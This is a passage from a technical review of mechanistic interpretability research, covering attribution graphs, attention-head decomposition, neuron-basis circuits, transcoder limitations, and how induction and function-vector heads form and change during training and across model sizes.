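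The same interaction can also produce wrong answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar even though the model did not know a correct answer. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less familiar researcher, the model declined without intervention, but activating the same features made it invent a paper.

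These experiments support the inhibitory link, but they don't show how many invented answers it explains. The graph captures only part of the mechanism, since the interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question.

Another team used sparse autoencoders to find directions for known and unknown names. They found that the direction for unknown names reduces the attention of heads that extract facts about the subject, so an unfamiliar name may weaken recall as well as strengthen refusal.

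### An addition feature in unlike contexts

Claude 3.5 Haiku solves "36+59=" along parallel paths. Some features estimate the size of the sum, while others compute its last digit. One feature on the last-digit path responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91. The model doesn't seem to have simply doubled the remaining digit, because 9 + 9 would explain the 98 but 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

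In the companion study, the 6-and-9 feature was active in text that does not mention addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In an academic citation, it helped the model calculate the publication year by adding the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal was founded, 1959. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

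This is strong evidence that arithmetic and citations share a computation, not just a location, because the new last digit was predictable from the intervention. Damage to a general-purpose component would not change the digit in a predictable way.

The model can also use the result of the same addition in different ways. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also help activate a path that uses 9 as an intermediate step towards 27. Other features determine whether the sum is the final answer.

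### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they miss much of what attention heads do. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the query and the key into features. A head's attention score, before the softmax, then becomes a sum over pairs:

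score = Σ (query feature's strength × key feature's strength × match between them)

Other terms cover constants and reconstruction error. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. Because a long connection can pass through a huge number of combinations of heads, the method uses autoencoders at every layer to break it into single steps.

In the Sally example, the induction heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of these heads, about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They needed to change fewer than half as many heads if they froze the attention of all the others, because other heads normally compensate, as they do in self-repair.

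Some heads seem to perform the same comparison on very different subjects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the colour to the fruit if the two match, and "discordance heads" do so if the two differ. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries reversed their attention and changed the answer from yes to no.

The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, but the matching features concerned numbers five apart instead of colours. Kamath and colleagues describe interventions only for the banana example, so the evidence for sums is weaker. Still, it suggests that two tasks can share a head's operation while using different features, whereas the jobs of L10H2 appear unrelated.

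The method does not fully explain attention, because a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. In later work on this problem, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the small sets of directions that cause a head to attend to a token (*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*). *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds such directions in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B for categories and for information that links related items in a prompt.

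The OpenMOSS team, including He and colleagues, has combined its attention units and transcoders in a single graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes these graphs available for Qwen3-1.7B.

Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attended to fewer tokens. On average, accounting for 90% of a connection between features then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The resulting circuits are easier to read, but they describe the altered model rather than the original GPT-2.

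### Circuits made of neurons

Tracing feature circuits may not require a trained dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using each neuron's activation before the MLP combines its neurons into one output. These circuits were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from the individual dimensions of that output.

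In one test, the model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Researchers used relevance patching to select about 200 neurons. When they set every other neuron to its average value, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

Arora and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups, including ones for Texas, capitals and "Austin". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the top answer, but changing those in the sixth, for states in general, did not. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital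 to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison kept the neurons with the highest activations, not those with the largest effect on the answer. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, but hundreds of them are still hard to interpret, and the neurons that matter can vary between examples of the same task.

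### What the features leave out

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes add back what the transcoder misses, so a graph's output would match the model's exactly even if the features did not explain the answer. In the 18-layer model, the replacement model without error nodes gave the same top token as the original on only half of a set of prompts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that removing error nodes from circuits of autoencoder features severely disrupts the model.

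For some prompts, error nodes leave almost all of the computation unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what triggered the refusal.

Newer transcoders reduce the problem only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. Over 100 prompts, the share of influence that reaches the answer without passing through an error node was 0.04 higher with this method than with a fixed number per layer.

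Even accurate features may interact differently from the parts they replace. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew in the layers after that. Long chains in a graph therefore need more direct testing than short ones.

Each graph also describes only one prompt and normally shows only active features. The graph for the Jordan question would omit the "can't answer" features that had been suppressed, although their suppression is part of the explanation. The researchers found this inhibition by comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts.

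Connections calculated from the transcoder's weights apply to every prompt, but many link features that are never active together. Filtering out these connections by how often their features occur together can also discard real inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time as it. This is a serious problem for finding circuits that oppose each other.

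The features depend on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to divide the word's uses even more finely. Two tasks can therefore share a feature in a small dictionary and have separate features in a large one, even though the model is the same.

The features a transcoder learns also depend partly on its random starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, retrained a transcoder from a different random start and looked for features that reappeared. About 9,800 features reappeared in a dictionary of 32,000, but only 22,000 in a dictionary of a million. In the smaller dictionary, most of the features that reappeared closely matched individual neurons.

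This makes neurons a more stable basis for comparing circuits, but not always a better one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons respond to more varied text when their weaker activations are included. Transcoders also had features for 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, while almost none of the phrases had a neuron. If a shared feature appears in only one trained dictionary, the overlap is much weaker evidence of a shared computation than an experiment like the citation test, in which researchers change the feature and predict a specific new answer.

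## How shared circuits form during training and change with model size

Researchers can find that two circuits share a head by studying a finished model, but not how they came to share it. One circuit may have grown out of the other, or one may be gradually displacing the other. To find out, researchers compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. They can also change the training, for instance by holding some weights fixed, and see which circuits still form.

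### Induction heads and function vector heads

Function vector heads carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as naming capitals. Researchers have proposed either these heads or induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

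They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the head's average attention, on a repeated string of random tokens, to the token that came next last time. The function vector score takes three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many correct prompts for a task, such as "Japan: Tokyo; France: Paris; Egypt:".
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is.
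3. Insert the average output into the run on the shuffled prompt, and measure how much the score of the right answer rises.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are related, since in most models the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

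This relation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared any head in the top 2% by function vector score, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, even when they spared the top induction heads.

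The result seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who credited induction heads with most in-context learning, but the two studies largely measured different abilities. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models.

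In the checkpoints of seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function vector heads into induction heads.

They suggest that induction may be an early step toward the function vector mechanism. Another possibility is that these heads still perform induction alongside other functions, which would lower their induction scores. The first explanation does not explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores, and the second does not easily explain why some heads that score low on induction still matter for accuracy.

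Function vector heads can also have opposing effects. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates "writers", which support the right answer, from "cancellers", which oppose it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six settings tested, but some of those heads helped on another task.

### Training a model to copy less

If a model must learn induction before it can develop function vector heads, one that barely learns induction should not develop them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model with Pythia's configuration. During training, they ignored the model's errors on the 31.7% of tokens that completed a token pair already seen in the text, so training did not directly reward copying them.

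At step 5,000, this model continued 13.3% of repeated random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens left the figure at 93.5%. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the first model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they attended to.

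Function vector heads still developed and mattered for few-shot tasks. This rules out the strong version of the stepping-stone account, in which many induction heads must suddenly form first. Weak induction may still have helped, because the training reduced copying but didn't eliminate it.

The study also suggests that copying can interfere with other few-shot learning. The table gives accuracy on tasks that require more than copying from the examples. In the "answer excluded" columns, no example has the same answer as the question.

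| Task | Ordinary model | Ordinary, answer excluded | Less copying | Less copying, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 2.7% | 17.4% | 36.8% |
| Sport a person plays | 23.3% | 10.1% | 28.6% | 42.8% |
| Capital of a country | 29.6% | 30.7% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Average of 34 tasks | 20.6% | 15.1% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

Much of the ordinary model's sentiment score seems to come from repeating labels in the examples. But when the examples exclude the correct answer, every label in the prompt is wrong, which also favours a model that has learned not to repeat them. The capitals task is a fairer comparison because its examples rarely contain the answer, and the model trained to copy less did better there too. Şahin and colleagues report similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters.

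### Cooperation and competition in a two-layer model

Small models allow a more direct test of how two strategies are related. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers without MLP blocks to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labelled drawings and a third to label, which showed the same character as one of the first two.

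Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could solve the task in more than one way. It could use in-context learning, by matching the third drawing to one of the others and copying its label, or it could memorise which label belongs to which character.

The model ended up with a hybrid of the two. It remembered the character's label but gave it only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Three tests separate the strategies. Suppose that in training, character X always has label 24 and Y always has label 25:

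| Test | Labelled drawings | Drawing to label | In-context answer | Hybrid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X is 0, Y is 1 | X | 0 | no basis to choose |
| Label without its character | V is 24, W is 31 | X | no basis to choose | 24 |
| Swapped labels | X is 25, Y is 24 | X | 25 | 24 |

In-context learning appeared early and dominated at first. It coexisted with the hybrid strategy from about 3 million to 20 million training prompts, and then the hybrid became dominant.

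In-context learning relied on the usual induction circuit, with previous-token heads in layer 1 and induction heads in layer 2. During the takeover, the layer 1 heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, while layer 2 hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues put the final layer 2 weights into earlier checkpoints, every checkpoint after the initial learning phase behaved much as it had before. When they instead froze layer 1 partway through training, the balance between the strategies stopped changing.

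The induction heads therefore remained when the model changed strategy, but they received different input. A researcher who looked only at layer 2 would have missed the change in strategy.

Two experiments by Singh and colleagues show that the shared layer helps in-context learning form. In both, they trained models on prompts with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve. A model trained from scratch made little progress for a long time, but a model with layer 2 fixed at its weights from the end of the original run, when the hybrid strategy dominated, learned quickly.

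Those weights had previously supported in-context learning, so the second experiment took layer 2 from a model that had seen only prompts suited to the hybrid strategy. These weights also made in-context learning possible, but only when taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million prompts into training. Earlier weights were not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

The strategies also compete, because they require layer 1 to do different things. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the model trained only for the hybrid strategy and continued training them on the original prompts. In-context learning appeared and then faded when they started from early checkpoints, but it never appeared when they started from later ones.

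### When in-context learning persists

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a loss function with four vectors, which the model learns by gradient descent:

loss = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The stars mark target values, and ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vectors b and c stand for the shared layer 2, a for the version of layer 1 that in-context learning needs, and d for the version that the hybrid needs. The final term penalises having both versions at once.

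In-context learning makes the squared error in the first bracket zero, but the bracket still contains μ. The hybrid makes the second factor zero, and therefore the whole product. In simulations, a developed faster than d because it had only 20 entries while d had 160, then fell back to zero as d caught up. When μ was set to zero, both solutions were equally good and the faster one persisted.

This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original prompts, the drawings to be matched were usually different versions of the same character, which makes matching harder. When Singh and colleagues used identical drawings instead, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer model. In a 12-layer model with MLP blocks, it had only partly faded with the original prompts, and it showed no sign of decline with identical drawings.

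In-context learning also needed varied training data. It dominated for a time with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, but did not appear with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each. The details of the model also mattered. The two-layer version needed learned position embeddings, and in some versions with MLP blocks, in-context learning faded and then returned.

Induction heads do not always need help from another strategy to form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model that needs only three parameters to form an induction head. When the researchers trained only those three, the head formed slightly faster.

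In-context learning can also fade without induction heads, as *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports in a one-layer model. The paper attributes the fading to a trade-off between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the general solution as a rough version of the memorised one, and a model passes through this rough version while it is still underfitting its data. On that view, the two solutions need not come from competing circuits.

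Separate evidence supports competition, however. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a model that either develops an induction head or memorises, depending on its training data. Slowing only the induction circuit's learning shifted the point at which the model switched between these outcomes. Competition and cooperation therefore both occur in some small models, but it is unclear how often either explains what happens in large ones.

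### IOI with two heads

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has 26 heads. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained much smaller models only on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence gives two names, repeats one, and ends with a marker. The model then has to produce the name that was not repeated.

With one layer and one head, the model could not tell which name was right and gave each a probability of about 50%. With one layer and two heads, it was always right. One head raised the scores of both names. The other mostly raised the right name and lowered the wrong one. In idealised form:

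(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 · right

A model with two layers and one head in each learned a different solution, in which the later head depended on the earlier one. Adhikari found that accuracy fell by nearly 100% when the earlier head's output was removed from the later head's queries, by 93% when it was removed from the values, and by 27% when it was removed from the keys. Even for such a simple task, the circuit depends on how the model's heads are arranged.

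Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex because those models perform many tasks. This is plausible for some of GPT-2's heads. A model trained only for IOI would have no use for the two negative heads, which help only in other text. It also wouldn't need the four induction heads and two previous-token heads, because duplicate-token heads can detect the repeated name. These eight heads may be in the circuit because the model had already learned them for other tasks.

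That is only an inference, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the other heads have the same explanation. The symbolic task has six names and 60 possible sequences, all of which appeared in every training batch. GPT-2 has to handle new sentences of varying length and choose from about 50,000 tokens, which might require a larger circuit even in a specialised model. It also has many more heads to spread the computation across. A fairer test would be to train models of GPT-2's size on natural IOI sentences alone, then add other tasks and see whether the circuit grows.

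### The same algorithm in different heads

Circuits in larger models keep changing after they form. In 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked the circuits for four tasks, including IOI, through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most models, regardless of size, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens and name movers appeared between 2 billion and 8 billion.

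Individual heads then changed function while performance stayed stable. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. L5H9, which promoted the next item in a sequence, lost this function near the end of training, just as L11H0 gained it.

To see whether the IOI algorithm changed too, the researchers measured three connections at different checkpoints, including the one from inhibition heads to name movers. For each, they compared the effect of ablating the expected heads with the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the full effect, and for more than 70% in the case of the heads that write the answer, with no dramatic shifts over time. The algorithm therefore seems more stable than the heads that carry it out, although other routes could still have grown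 or shrunk.

Later studies found similar turnover. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that two heads in layer 15 of Pythia-1B at first carried most of the information for subject-verb agreement, but L13H7 had become the most important head by step 18,000. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that component reuse in OLMo-2-1B declined mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion training tokens.

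*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared the first induction heads to appear with the final ones in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. The two sets overlapped little, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.29 to 0.33. In OLMo-1B, the final set kept all the early heads and added new ones, but in the other two models some of the strongest early heads stopped performing induction.

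Whether those heads still contributed to induction depended on what they became. In Pythia-1B, three of them came to attend mainly to the first token. Removing them lowered accuracy on an induction task by 10.2 points early in training but had no harmful effect at the end. In OLMoE, L6H1 lost the attention pattern of an induction head and became a duplicate-token head, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

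The components in a circuit can change during training, which is a problem for anyone who uses a circuit to decide which parts of a model to train further. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that circuits traced beforehand left out components that became important later. On arithmetic, results were best when the selected circuit had grown to nearly 80% of the components, so the selection left out only about a fifth of them.

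### Model size and architecture

In the 2024 study, larger Pythia models had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The larger models' circuits also changed less from one checkpoint to the next.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the type of attention matters more than model size. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh removed the most important heads one after another and counted how many removals it took to reduce performance by 80%. The recall figures are for facts that all three models in a family knew.

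| Model | IOI | Repeated tokens | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The families differ strikingly, but the count does not measure circuit size, because it also depends on whether the heads work in series or back each other up. A single removal may also disable more heads in Qwen than in Pythia, since Venkatesh notes that ablating a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In these Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set.

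In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both IOI and recall was in layer 0. Removing every head in that layer cut recall by more than 90%. A head that early may do general processing rather than belong to either circuit. Some of the counts are also doubtful. Pythia-160M failed the repeated-token task here, though other studies found working induction heads in it, and the paper gives the number of removals for recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B as both one and eight.

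Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The recall prompts also differed, with plain sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen. The results show that circuits can differ greatly between model families at similar sizes, but not that grouped-query attention is the cause.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison of three models, each with 36 layers of computation, trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The standard model had 36 separate layers from the start, the grown model began with four and added more by duplicating layers, and the looped model ran a block of eight layers twice. Removing the top induction heads harmed few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.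 In the grown model, most strong induction heads descended from heads that performed induction before the layers were duplicated.

This limits what researchers can learn about large models by studying much smaller ones. Finding inhibition heads or name movers in a small model is a good reason to look for them in a larger model from the same family. It is weak evidence of which heads they will be, how many there are, or how much the model depends on them. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Extrapolating from that model would have given the wrong answer at 7 billion parameters, and the largest current models are far bigger than that.
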